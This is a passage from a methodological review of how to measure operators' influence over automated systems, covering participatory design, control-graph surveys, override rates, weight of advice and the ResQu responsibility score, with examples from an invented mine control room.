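| Let grader drivers stop trucks on their own road | Rejected | Stopping rights were outside the project's scope | Project sponsor, before the first workshop |
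| Lower the alert threshold for standing water in the wet season | Rejected | A trial produced too many false alarms | Engineering manager |

The last two rejections differ in how much influence the controllers had. The engineering manager tried the lower threshold and rejected it based on the evidence, so the controllers at least had enough influence to get a trial. The sponsor had ruled out any change to stopping rights before the controllers spoke, so no argument from them could have changed that decision within the project.

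Adoption can overstate influence as well. Suppose the software vendor had already planned five of the 12 adopted changes. The controllers then influenced at most seven, or 23% of their proposals. A researcher should get a copy of the vendor's plans before the workshops start, because afterwards it will be hard to tell who thought of each change first.

The count also gives a new font the same weight as a new right to stop the system. Weighting the proposals by importance would make the score more sensitive, but the weights would reflect the researcher's opinion. It is simpler to report the results by decision type, using the same list as the coded role description. Readers can then see whether the controllers changed the decisions that the readers consider most important.

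### When operators shape the design but not the decisions

Suppose the controllers persuade the engineers to make every truck stop automatically when a rain gauge passes a limit. The controllers have had a large influence on the design, but on the next wet night the trucks stop without them, and they have fewer decisions left to influence. They may be happy with this, since nobody will ask them to justify the lost production.

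Operators can also receive authority over decisions in a process they did not design. *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity* (2021) describes an industrial inspection project in aeronautics in which the design team gave operators the final decision on each part because safety was paramount. The team had studied the operators' work first, but according to the paper, the team made this choice. If the operators' judgments then changed which parts passed, the operators had decision influence, even though the team had set the central rule of the process.

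At the mine, the design team adopted none of the controllers' four route proposals unchanged, yet the superintendent accepts the controllers' informal route suggestions almost every time. A record of the proposals would show that the controllers had little influence over the routing rules, but they might still have strongly influenced where the trucks went, which a record of actual route choices could show.

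Measures of design influence and decision influence may also describe different people. A controller who joins after the redesign may use a command that a predecessor argued for, and a controller who helped design the command may have moved to another job. Researchers who compare the two measures should therefore state whether they are comparing individuals or the whole group of controllers.

### Two multi-drone projects

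*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes the participatory approach behind two ongoing projects. NAMUR concerns search and rescue and firefighting, where a team may have only minutes to act. PERSIST concerns drones that monitor and guard critical infrastructure over many shifts. The approach builds on earlier co-design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant.

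The researchers begin with concrete scenarios and demonstrations to map work practices, decision points and moments when people have too much to think about. They then show successive prototypes to the people who would use them. Researchers and users use each prototype to negotiate what the AI should do, which actions need explicit authorisation, and what evidence and uncertainty the system must display. Practitioners wanted drones that could operate without constant attention but that they could still understand, constrain and override.

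In the current prototype, five AI agents based on large language models break a command in ordinary language into smaller tasks. One of them, the Swarm Agent, handles requests to move the drones, and an operator must preview and confirm each one. Merritt and colleagues have demonstrated the system controlling ground and aerial vehicles live.

This is good evidence that a participatory process can identify where authority matters, but it does not measure anyone's influence. The position paper does not list practitioners' proposals or what became of them. For example, the confirmation rule may have come from the researchers, from firefighters in the earlier studies, or from both, since NAMUR's own objectives include a system that proposes actions and humans who authorise them. The paper also does not report how often operators refused or altered a previewed action, which would be a first step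 towards measuring their influence on decisions.

Merritt and colleagues recommend that future evaluations assess situation awareness, trust, coordination effort and support for accountable review after a mission. An operator could do well on all of these while approving every request unchanged. If the review trail also recorded refusals, it could supply the missing data on how much operators really decide.

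They also want domain experts to be able to adjust constraints quickly. If a fire commander could change a drone's limits during a mission, the commander would make some of the choices that engineers normally make in advance. A researcher would then have to log changes to settings during missions as well as proposals made in workshops.

### The criticism that participation is superficial

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to cover exploitative or extractive involvement. They describe three forms of participation. People may contribute work, often unpaid and without knowing it, as when they label images to pass a website's security check. They may also be consulted briefly, or be long-term partners who benefit from the project. Consultation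 is the most likely form in a control-room redesign, and it can be done only for show. For example, where cities require a workshop before they approve a building project, experts may hold one but disregard the participants' recommendations.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI in public services. Expert institutions define the problem, choose the metrics and control updates, while the public gives feedback but has no decision rights.

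Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers that described participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had worked on them.

| What the project did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Involved participants in shaping the user interface | 80 |
| Engaged the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
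| Took participants' input on the model, its objectives or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Kept community stakeholders involved throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The pattern resembles that of the invented mine, where operators had plenty of say over screens and very little over thresholds. The last row is less damning than it looks, because every project in the sample was an AI project from the start. Published papers may leave out some of what happened. The sample also covers fields such as education and healthcare as well as robots, so the percentages may not apply to control rooms.

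A newer collection seems at first to contradict these results. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found that participation was most often in problem formulation, evaluation and governance, and less often in developing or training models. Participants in that sample apparently had more say over a project's purpose. But Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and excluded those that merely tested a product on users. A documented mechanism is also an opportunity to influence the design, which people may or may not have managed to use. (The catalogue's term for this is "decision influence", although it covers decisions about building and governing a system, so most of it is design influence in the sense used here.)

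Participation can be worthwhile even when a project falls short of the ideal. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that people who live with a technology's consequences should have a say in it, and that Scandinavian workers resisted change less because they had influence over the change. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, cite studies in logistics, agriculture and clinical decision support which suggest that involving frontline users can improve performance and uncover risks that developers miss. They also found that most participation is brief or confined to one phase.

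Some of the practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation as better than none. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours. Whether two hours is enough depends on what the organisation wants to claim afterwards. A two-hour session could easily reveal the parked grader, which is useful to know even if the company ignores every proposal. The same session would be very poor evidence that controllers had shaped the system. The critics are therefore most persuasive about design influence, and they give researchers a good reason to record what the organisers had ruled out before the session.

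### Who takes part, and who else is in the room

Project leads chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined. Some leads recruited whoever was easiest to reach, and one interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". At the mine, a project lead might invite day-shift controllers who get on well with the engineers. The engineers would probably like their proposals, so the adoption rate would overstate how much influence controllers have in general. Night-shift staff, who have fewer managers around and perhaps more workarounds, would be missing.

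Practical costs also affect who attends. A participant in one of Mushkani and colleagues' workshops said that monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. A controller might need someone to cover the shift. A researcher can reduce the bias by inviting people from every shift, recording who declined and why, and accepting written proposals from those who could not attend.

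Facilitators also influence the results, because they choose the examples and write up what people meant. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) describes how "brokers" struggle to fit participants' messy contributions into machine learning's rigid data formats. Something similar could happen at the mine if a controller complained about who sets the thresholds and the facilitator wrote down "improve alerts". The proposal might then count as adopted even if the alerts only changed colour. Reading each entry back to the person whose comment it records would catch this.

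Examples can give participants ideas they would not otherwise have had. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), a study of educators, participants first described their existing practice, then examined a shared example, and then rearranged its parts or created new ones. The researchers tracked when each idea appeared, which let them separate the participants' own concerns from reactions to the example. Researchers can do the same with a proposal record by noting whether each idea came before or after the facilitator's demonstration.

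Facilitators can also limit their own involvement. In *Affordances and Design Principles of The Political Left and Right* (2024), the researchers gave their co-design groups assignments and kept time, but otherwise left them alone to avoid affecting how they reasoned. This removes the facilitator's influence on the discussion but may increase that of confident participants, who can dominate a group that nobody is chairing. Asking everyone to write down their proposals before the discussion would preserve the ideas of quieter people.

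Including managers is a harder problem because operators may not speak openly in front of them. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, who most often said they kept concerns from their superiors because they feared being labelled or viewed negatively. A controller who marks roads as "under inspection" to redirect trucks without the superintendent's approval is unlikely to explain this in front of the superintendent. The researcher would then miss the workaround and might conclude that controllers have no influence over routes.

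Keeping managers away altogether also has a drawback, because they often have the authority to accept a proposal. An industry researcher told Delgado and colleagues of having to "fight more with management" to make participants' interests a priority. As a compromise, the controllers could meet alone first and send anonymous proposals to the managers, who would have to answer each one in writing. To estimate the effect of the managers' presence, the researcher could have some crews begin with a joint session and others with a private one, then compare how many workarounds and proposals about stopping rights each group raises in that first session.

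## Can surveys show who has influence?

An operator who would not admit to a workaround in front of a manager may still report it on a confidential questionnaire. Researchers can also give questionnaires to every shift at little cost and repeat them after the rules or software change. Questionnaires measure perceived influence, meaning the influence that operators or their colleagues report. This can differ from decision influence because people may overrate a colleague with an impressive title or fail to notice how much the software decides.

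### Tannenbaum's control graph

The best-known survey method is the control graph, which the psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed. Tannenbaum, in *Control in Organizations* (1962), defined control as any process in which a person or group intentionally affects what others will do, and authority as the right to exercise control. Control in this sense is close to decision influence, although a questionnaire captures only people's impressions of it. (It has little to do with the engineering theory of feedback, as *Control Theory Using Control Graph* points out.)

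In a typical version, employees rate how much "say or influence" each group has, in general, on what goes on in their department. The scale runs from 1 ("little or no influence") to 5 ("a very great deal of influence"). The researcher plots each group's average rating, with the groups in order of rank from highest on the left, and joins the points.

The slope of the line shows how respondents think influence is distributed. A line that falls from left to right means managers have more influence than workers, and a flat line means all levels have the same amount. The line's average height shows the total amount of influence respondents see in the workplace, which can differ between two workplaces with the same slope.

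Tannenbaum reproduces an example from Mann and Hoffman, who compared an older power plant with a newer, more automated one. The workers gave these average ratings:

| | Older plant | Newer plant |
|---|---|---|
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 |
| Workers | 2.64 | 3.12 |
| **Average height** | **3.21** | **3.70** |
| **Drop from front office to workers** | **1.92** | **1.36** |

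The newer plant's line is higher and falls less from end to end. Workers in the older plant rated foremen below themselves, while those in the newer plant rated foremen above themselves. The comparison between foremen and workers is shaky, however, because the questions were worded differently. Workers rated how much say the foremen and the front office had, but for themselves they rated how much say their foreman *gave* them. A crew that settled most things without asking the foreman could therefore have scored low.

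The ratings also can't show that automation gave the workers more influence, because the newer plant had fewer employees, and their jobs required more knowledge and responsibility. Nobody rated how much influence the automatic equipment had.

### Can everyone gain influence?

Tannenbaum's most distinctive claim is that total influence is not fixed, so workers can gain influence without managers losing any. If a supervisor leaves subordinates alone and ignores their wishes, neither side has much influence on the other. Both have more if the supervisor asks for suggestions and acts on them, and subordinates respond to the supervisor's requests in return.

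The same can happen with decision influence. Suppose the dispatch software at the invented mine chooses every route during a storm, and nobody questions it. The superintendent and the controller then start discussing the routes. The superintendent's knowledge of the production plan and the controller's knowledge of the wet ramps may both change where the trucks go, so both people gain influence. That influence comes from the software, but a graph that covered only people would show only the increase.

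Tannenbaum's evidence came mostly from comparing successful groups with less successful ones. In a company with 31 departments doing much the same work, employees in the most productive third gave managers, supervisors and workers higher ratings for influence than employees in the least productive third did. A comparison of 40 insurance agencies gave a similar result. In more than 100 local branches of the League of Women Voters, members had more influence in the effective branches than in the less effective ones, and leaders had no less influence. But a study of 30 car dealerships found no relationship between total influence and success.

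Success may also affect the ratings. In a 1975 experiment, Barry Staw told groups at random that they had done well or badly on a task. Members of the groups told they had done well rated influence within their group higher. A productive department's control graph could likewise be high because its members know the department is doing well.

Better evidence comes from a large clerical organisation that let about 200 clerks make decisions people at higher levels had previously made, about work assignments, vacation schedules, overtime and the length of breaks. The clerks reported more control for themselves without reporting a corresponding loss for supervisors and managers, so perceived influence, at least, was not a fixed sum. The benefit for performance is less clear, because productivity also rose in another group whose control the organisation had reduced.

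### Adding the autonomous system

A researcher could adapt the control graph to human-autonomy teams by adding the autonomous system to the list of groups. Lawrence Rhoades set a partial precedent in a thesis on the influence of customers and local union officials, who are outside the company's chain of command. But both of those groups are people, so rating software is a new use of the method and needs its own validation.

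Software is difficult to place on the graph. Suppose the mine's controllers rate the mine manager 4.5, the superintendent 3.5 and themselves 2.5. The line through these ratings falls by 1 point per level and has an average height of 3.5. They then give the dispatch software a 4. If the software is placed to the right of the controllers, the best-fitting straight line falls by only 0.25 per level, but if it is placed just to their left, the line falls by 0.55. The average height rises to about 3.6 in both cases, although nobody's influence has changed. It is safer to plot the software as a separate point and calculate the slope and height from the people alone.

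Respondents may also disagree about what they are rating. One controller might give the software a 5 because it proposes every route, while another gives it a 1 because engineers wrote its rules. Tannenbaum's definition does not resolve this disagreement, because it requires control to be intentional and dispatch software arguably has no intentions. The researcher could instead ask how much the software's proposals affect the routes trucks take, and ask separately about the engineers and the vendor.

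To validate the new question, the researcher could ask some controllers, as they answer it, what they count as the software's influence. A simulator would allow a stronger test. Without telling the controllers, the researcher could vary how often the software's route goes ahead whatever the controller does, perhaps from 20% to 80% of the time. If the controllers' ratings of the software's influence don't rise with that share, the question isn't measuring that influence.

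### Comparing rules with influence in twelve countries

The control graph does not show formal authority. The Industrial Democracy in Europe project, which published its main report in 1981, collected data on both rules and influence. It covered 134 establishments in eleven European countries and Israel. For each of sixteen decisions, from working conditions to major investments, the researchers coded what laws, agreements and company rules allowed each group to do. About 1,000 managers and employee representatives then rated each group's influence over the same decisions on a five-point scale. The researchers also asked nearly 8,000 employees about their own involvement.

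To grade a right to participate, researchers need steps with clear meanings. Dachler and Wilpert proposed a continuum of this kind in 1978:

1. Employees receive no advance information about the decision.
2. They receive information in advance.
3. They can give an opinion.
4. The decision-makers take their opinion into account.
5. They have a veto, so the decision needs their agreement.
6. The decision is entirely in their hands.

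The project graded formal rules in a similar way, from no rule to a group having the final say. These steps are easier to interpret than "a great deal of influence", because two people can check whether a rule requires consultation. At the mine, the controller's right to propose new alert thresholds would be at step 3, since nobody has to respond.

The continuum works less well for the stop command. It assumes that people with more say also have the information that comes with the lower steps. But on the day rain washes out the edge of the road, the controller can veto the trucks' movements but has no information about the hazard, which puts the controller at steps 5 and 1 at once. Researchers should record access to information and power over the decision separately for operators who depend on a machine's sensors.

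The project's main finding was that groups with stronger formal rights to participate tended to have more influence. This is evidence that written rules matter, and the coded rules came from a different source than the ratings. But the raters knew the rules too. A manager who is unsure how much influence a works council has over dismissals may answer from memory of the law, which would strengthen the association without measuring practice. Establishments in the same country also share national laws, so the 134 establishments provide fewer than 134 independent comparisons. Finally, groups that already have influence may use it to win better rules, which would produce the same association.

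About ten years later, the researchers repeated the study in many of the same organisations. *Industrial Democracy in Europe Revisited* (IDE International Research Group, 1993) reports the results for ten European countries, including Poland, and also discusses Israel and Japan. The overall distribution of influence had changed little, and most of it was still at the top. This stability makes it unlikely that the original ratings were mostly noise, but they could still be inaccurate, because people's assumptions about who runs a company can be stable too.

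Formal rules are also only part of the explanation. *Literature review on direct worker participation* (Franca, Kirov and Tros, 2024) reports large differences between European countries in how much influence direct participation gives workers. In the qualitative studies it covers, the effectiveness of participation depended on conditions such as job autonomy, managers' attitudes and the right combination of formal and informal channels. Controllers at a mine could therefore be given a weekly meeting with the engineers and still gain very little influence.

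### Following one workplace through a change

Following one workplace over time can show what happens when an employer changes its rules, which comparing countries cannot. Long did this in a 1981 study of an electronics firm that introduced formal ways for employees to share in ownership and decisions. Long examined how much influence people thought each group had and how much they wanted it to have. This design keeps the country and industry constant, but other events at the firm during that time can still affect the answers.

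Asking about desired influence is useful because a change in the rules can also change people's expectations. Tannenbaum's clerks were more satisfied with their company and their supervisors after they gained control, but less satisfied with what they had accomplished by the end of the day. Tannenbaum suggested that their standards had become harder to meet. If controllers similarly raise their standard for "a great deal of influence" after a redesign, their ratings could stay at 3 even if they affect twice as many decisions.

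Ratings of desired influence also depend on who answers. In 98% of the organisations in one set of Tannenbaum's surveys, workers on average felt they had less control than they should. None of the groups of supervisors who answered the same questions thought workers should have more. A mine that surveyed only superintendents might conclude that its controllers already had enough influence.

### The problem with influence "in general"

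Gundelach and Tetzschner (1976) criticised the control-graph method. Moch, Cammann and Cooke (1976) argued in *A Subsystem Approach to the Measurement of Influence in Organizations* that people can have a lot of influence over one kind of decision and little over another. A measure that combines different kinds of decisions will therefore be imprecise, and its results will depend on which kinds the questionnaire happens to include.

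Moch and colleagues tested this argument at a manufacturer with an assembly line (80 employees) and an engineering firm (217). They asked about influence over three main kinds of decision:

- **Work:** for example, how employees do their own jobs.
- **Coordination:** for example, how to settle disagreements within a work group.
- **Personnel:** firing, promotion and pay rises.

The researchers had planned a fourth category, material resources, but dropped it because the manufacturer's employees gave inconsistent answers about equipment, supplies and cash.

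Influence over work was clearly distinct from influence over personnel. After correction for measurement error, their correlation was 0.35 at the manufacturer and 0.42 at the engineering firm (a correlation of 1 would mean they were indistinguishable). Influence over work and influence over coordination were fairly distinct at the manufacturer (0.50) but much less so at the engineering firm (0.78). Moch and colleagues suggested that the firms differed because the engineers designed parts that depended on one another's drawings, so they had to coordinate constantly as they worked. On the assembly line, planners did most of the coordination in advance.

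A researcher therefore can't just copy a list of domains from another workplace. At the mine, controllers might treat stopping and restarting trucks as one kind of influence, even though the role description gives them very different rights over each.

The researchers also asked employees how influential they felt in general, using questions such as how much say they had over how decisions were made. For staff without supervisory or professional roles, they then correlated the answers with each specific kind of influence:

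| Kind of influence | Manufacturer | Engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Coordination | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Personnel | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Feeling influential in general was most closely related to influence over one's own work, and almost unrelated to influence over pay, promotion and firing. The questions differed from Tannenbaum's and the groups were small (58 and 76 people), but the result is a strong reason to be cautious about asking about influence "in general". A controller who can stop any truck might rate controllers' influence as 4, despite having no say over the thresholds for alerts.

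Survey questions about separate domains may not measure separate kinds of influence, however. In *The Construct Validation of the Measurement of Individual Power in Organizations*, Rubin (1990) sent surveys to 1,200 pairs of employees, with 34 questions about one person's power over six aspects of the other's work life. A single underlying factor accounted for all six, so Rubin combined them into one index. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a boss may well have power over every part of a subordinate's work while the subordinate influences only some kinds of decision. Researchers therefore have to test whether the domains are distinct.

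Rubin's measures of authority also overlapped with the measures of power and dependence. This is a particular problem when comparing formal authority with influence, because respondents who confuse the two will make the gap between them look smaller than it is. *Reliability and Validity of Scales of Centralization, Formalization, and Control* found serious validity problems in two indices of how far an organisation formalises its jobs. It is better to take formal authority from coded role documents and use the survey only for perceived influence.

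### Can respondents agree, and can they be wrong?

In 1984, Markham, Bonjean and Corder tested the control graph in six government offices and found serious problems with its reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example when different people rate the same group, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable measure can still be invalid, but a very unreliable one has little validity for any purpose.

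The graph can hide unreliable ratings because it plots averages. Suppose five controllers give the dispatch software a 1 and five give it a 5. The graph shows a 3, although none of them saw the software as moderately influential. The two groups may work different shifts, or they may have understood the question differently. Reporting the spread of ratings as well as the average would at least reveal the disagreement.

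Other methods of collecting opinions have produced much better agreement. According to *Power and Politics*, Salancik and Pfeffer asked 10 of a company's 21 department managers to rank all 21 by influence. The managers agreed almost completely on the top five and the bottom five. The main differences arose because individuals ranked themselves higher than their colleagues did.

These rankings suggest that people can recognise very influential and very uninfluential colleagues. They are weaker evidence about the middle of a list, where an operator may well be, and a ranking can't show how large the differences are. The managers viewed themselves generously, which suggests that operators' self-ratings should be compared with ratings from colleagues. Even unanimous ratings can be wrong, because a team can share a mistaken belief, for example that a stop command always reaches the truck in time.

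### Which repairs work

Asking about particular decisions best answers the objection that "influence in general" is too vague. At the mine, the questionnaire could ask separately about stopping, routing, restarting and alert thresholds, following the same list as the coded role description. The researcher could then compare formal rights with influence ratings for each decision, as the Industrial Democracy in Europe project did.

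Vague scale labels require a different repair. The steps in Dachler and Wilpert's continuum give respondents something more definite to report, although "my opinion is taken into account" still asks them to guess what happened in someone else's mind. Another option is item response theory, which Schwenk used in proposing an instrument to measure social influence. It estimates influence from several statements, taking account of how much influence a party would need for people to agree with each one. In the simplest version, the probability that a respondent agrees with a statement is

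*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)^)

where *θ* is the party's perceived influence, *b* is the difficulty of the statement and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose the software has a *θ* of 1. Controllers would agree 88% of the time with an easy statement such as "the software sometimes affects a truck's route" (*b* = −1), but only 27% of the time with a harder one such as "trucks follow the software's route even when I object" (*b* = 2). This avoids assuming that the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale means the same as the step from 4 to 5. It estimates perceptions more carefully, but they are still perceptions.

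Using more raters helps with random disagreement. If *r* is the correlation between two individual raters, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.3, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. But the formula counts anything the raters share as reliability, including a shared mistake. If ten controllers all overestimate how much influence the stop command gives, their ratings will be very consistent but wrong.

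Researchers can detect shared mistakes only with evidence from outside the questionnaire. Brass found that employees' positions in workflow, communication and friendship networks were strongly related to how influential others thought those employees were, and to their later promotion. This shows that such ratings are not arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because a reputation for influence can itself lead to promotion, and a well-connected person may only pass on messages, like the radio clerk at the mine.

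Questions about specific recent events are easier to check. After each shift, the researcher could choose three truck stops from the log and ask the controller, the superintendent and a field supervisor who or what caused each one. Suppose the controllers credit themselves with most of the stops, but the timings show that the trucks were usually braking before the command arrived. A different scale or more raters would not remove this discrepancy, because the controllers have accurately reported a mistaken belief. Experiments that compare how responsible people feel with their calculated responsibility are designed to measure the same kind of discrepancy.

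## How can influence be calculated from operators' decisions?

Formulas for estimating decision influence use a log that pairs each recommendation with the operator's response, and don't depend on anyone's impressions of that influence. But the log contains only what happened, so each formula has to assume something about what would have happened otherwise.

### The override rate

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the operator does not follow. Suppose that in each of 1,000 alerts, the software at the invented mine recommends stopping a truck or letting it continue, and the controller makes the final choice.

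| Software's recommendation | Controller stops the truck | Controller lets it continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Continue | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| **Total** | **188** | **812** | **1,000** |

The controller overrode 20 recommendations to stop and 8 to continue, so the override rate is 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%.

The controller's influence depends on what would have happened without them. If the software would have carried out its own recommendations, the controller changed 28 decisions. If trucks stop only on a human command, none of the 188 stops would have happened without the controller. If a different controller would have been on shift, the influence depends on what that person would have done. The table also leaves out hazards for which the software raised no alert.

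The rate also does not show why the controller accepted the other 972 recommendations, because agreement, inattention and Woods's double-bind all look the same in the log. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that people who accept every suggestion from an accurate system may perform well while merely complying with it.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because an override counts as influence even when it is a mistake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of the overrides were mistakes. A company that treats frequent overrides as proof of good oversight could be rewarding its operators for making decisions worse.

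### Weight of advice

When a decision is a number, a researcher can measure how far advice moves it. Most such studies use the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" makes an initial estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the controller expects a wet ramp to be usable in 40 minutes, the software advises 60, and the controller settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75. The controller moved three-quarters of the way to the software's figure, so the controller's first estimate has a weight of only 0.25.

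The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it is unstable when the two are close. If the controller starts at 59, receives advice of 60 and ends at 62, the weight is 3. Researchers often exclude small gaps and limit the ratios to between 0 and 1, but these choices can affect the results. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, participants gave an "enterprise" AI an average weight of 0.38 and a "personal" AI 0.41, after the researchers excluded gaps below five units and limited the ratios. When the researchers instead fitted a single weight for each AI to all the rounds together, the enterprise AI had the higher weight, 0.65 compared with 0.55, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

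A weight fitted by least squares depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the operator's first estimate. For example, a controller might ignore advice that differs from their estimate by 10 minutes but move 80 minutes towards advice that differs by 100. The weights for these two rounds are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4, but the least-squares fit gives 0.79. Researchers should therefore choose between averaging and fitting before they see the data.

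Measuring how far an operator's answer moves towards the advice doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to stop a truck. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual alternative, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice. Both measures require an initial judgement, which an ordinary control-room log does not contain.

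### Deriving the ResQu score

Douer and Meyer's ResQu score can be calculated without an initial judgement. It measures how much uncertainty about the final action remains once the automation's information and outputs are known. Douer and Meyer attribute that remaining uncertainty to the human and call the result the person's causal responsibility.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. An action that is always the same has an entropy of 0, and one that is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For a final action *Z* whose possible values have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

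*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Conditional entropy, *H*(*Z*|*Y*), is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the recommendation *Y* is known. To find it, a researcher calculates the entropy separately for each recommendation and averages the results, giving more weight to the recommendations that occur more often. Dividing the remaining uncertainty by the original uncertainty gives the simple form of the score:

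ResQu score = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

For the 1,000 haul-truck alerts, the calculation has four steps:

1. The controller stops 18.8% of the trucks, so *H*(*Z*) is −0.188 log₂ 0.188 − 0.812 log₂ 0.812, or 0.697 bits.
2. The controller stops 90% of trucks after a recommendation to stop, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and 1% after a recommendation to continue, which leaves 0.0808 bits.
3. The software recommends stopping in 20% of alerts, so *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.0808, or 0.158 bits.
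4. The score is 0.158 / 0.697, or about 0.23.

The score means that 23% of the uncertainty about whether a truck would stop remains after the software makes its recommendation. It does not mean that the controller decided 23% of the alerts. The score is much higher than the 2.8% override rate because there was limited uncertainty to begin with. Someone who always guessed "continue" would be right 81% of the time.

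An equivalent formula is [*H*(*Z*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*Z*), where *H*(*Z*,*Y*) is the entropy of the action and the recommendation together. Several of Douer and Meyer's later papers mistakenly subtract *H*(*Z*), the entropy of the person's action, instead of *H*(*Y*), which gives 0.26 with the haul-truck numbers. The formula in those papers is worth checking against the original.

### What the score cannot tell apart

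A controller who decides every alert by tossing a coin scores 1, the maximum, because the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision. A controller who always reaches the same answer as the software scores 0, whether they investigate every hazard independently or accept every recommendation without looking.

A high override rate does not always mean a high score. A controller who does the opposite of every recommendation has an override rate of 100% but a score of 0, because the recommendation perfectly predicts the action. If the controller stops every truck, there is no uncertainty about the action, so the score is undefined.

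Some of these results are defensible. Douer and Meyer set out to measure a person's *unique* contribution, and a controller who always agrees with the software adds nothing that the software could not have supplied. The controller who tosses a coin does determine which trucks stop. But Douer and Meyer also offer the score as a measure of meaningful human control, and few people would call control by coin toss meaningful.

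A controller who uses skilled judgement consistently can also score 0. The general formula accounts for everything the automation senses and concludes, as well as its recommendation. Suppose the controller stops a truck whenever the screen shows heavy dust, even if the software recommends continuing. Someone who knew the dust reading and the recommendation could predict every stop, so the general score would be 0, even though the controller had overruled the software because of what the dust meant. Adding more of the automation's information can lower the true score but never raise it, so the 0.23 calculated from the recommendations alone is an upper limit on the general score for those 1,000 alerts.

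The model also assumes that no information is lost or distorted within the team. If a faulty radio link dropped one stop command in twenty, the formula would count the resulting unpredictability as the controller's contribution. A researcher can check for this by comparing the commands the controller sent with what the trucks did.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) takes a different approach for agents that move around one another, such as vehicles in traffic. Its metric is based on how much one agent's movements reduce the actions open to others, and it applies to people and machines in the same way. It could suit a study of a pickup driver and a haul truck on the same road, but it seems less suited to a controller who sends commands from a distant city and is not moving in that space.

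### Stable behaviour and known probabilities

The ResQu score assumes the team is stationary, meaning the probabilities don't change over time, and ergodic, meaning a long enough record represents the team's behaviour as a whole. Learning, fatigue or a software update can break these assumptions.

Combining records from periods when an operator behaved differently can cause a large error in the score. Suppose the software recommends stopping in half of all alerts. In the first month, a new controller ignores the recommendations and stops trucks at random half the time, which gives a score of 1. In the second month, the controller follows every recommendation and scores 0. If both months have the same number of alerts, the combined record gives a score of 0.81, which matches neither month nor their average of 0.5. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in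 Intelligent Systems*, recommend limiting the calculation to stable periods where possible.

The researcher also has to know the probabilities or estimate them from enough decisions, which is difficult when the events that matter are rare. In the haul-truck example, the controller stopped only 8 trucks that the software would have let continue. The score would be 0.19 with 4 such stops and 0.29 with 16. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score with different inputs, and the resulting range is more informative than a single score to two decimal places.

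### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer also use the model to predict how much a perfectly rational person should contribute. The prediction depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell two kinds of event apart. If the machine is much better at this, a rational person will usually follow it, so the predicted score will be low.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. The students acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting items represented by rectangles. Defective items made up 40% of the total and were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of good items. A red or green signal showed how an automated system had classified each item. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one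 for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

In the first experiment, 30 of the 60 participants saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and the other 30 saw easier ones. Everyone worked with two systems. The poor one flagged 69% of defective items and 31% of good ones, and the better one flagged 87% of defective items and 13% of good ones. Participants completed 100 trials with each system, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

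In the second experiment, 30 new participants worked with the harder rectangles and two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One system flagged items at the same threshold a rational participant would use. The other was far more cautious, flagging 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones.

| Experiment | Participants' ability | System | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
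|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Poor | Good, same threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Poor | Good, cautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

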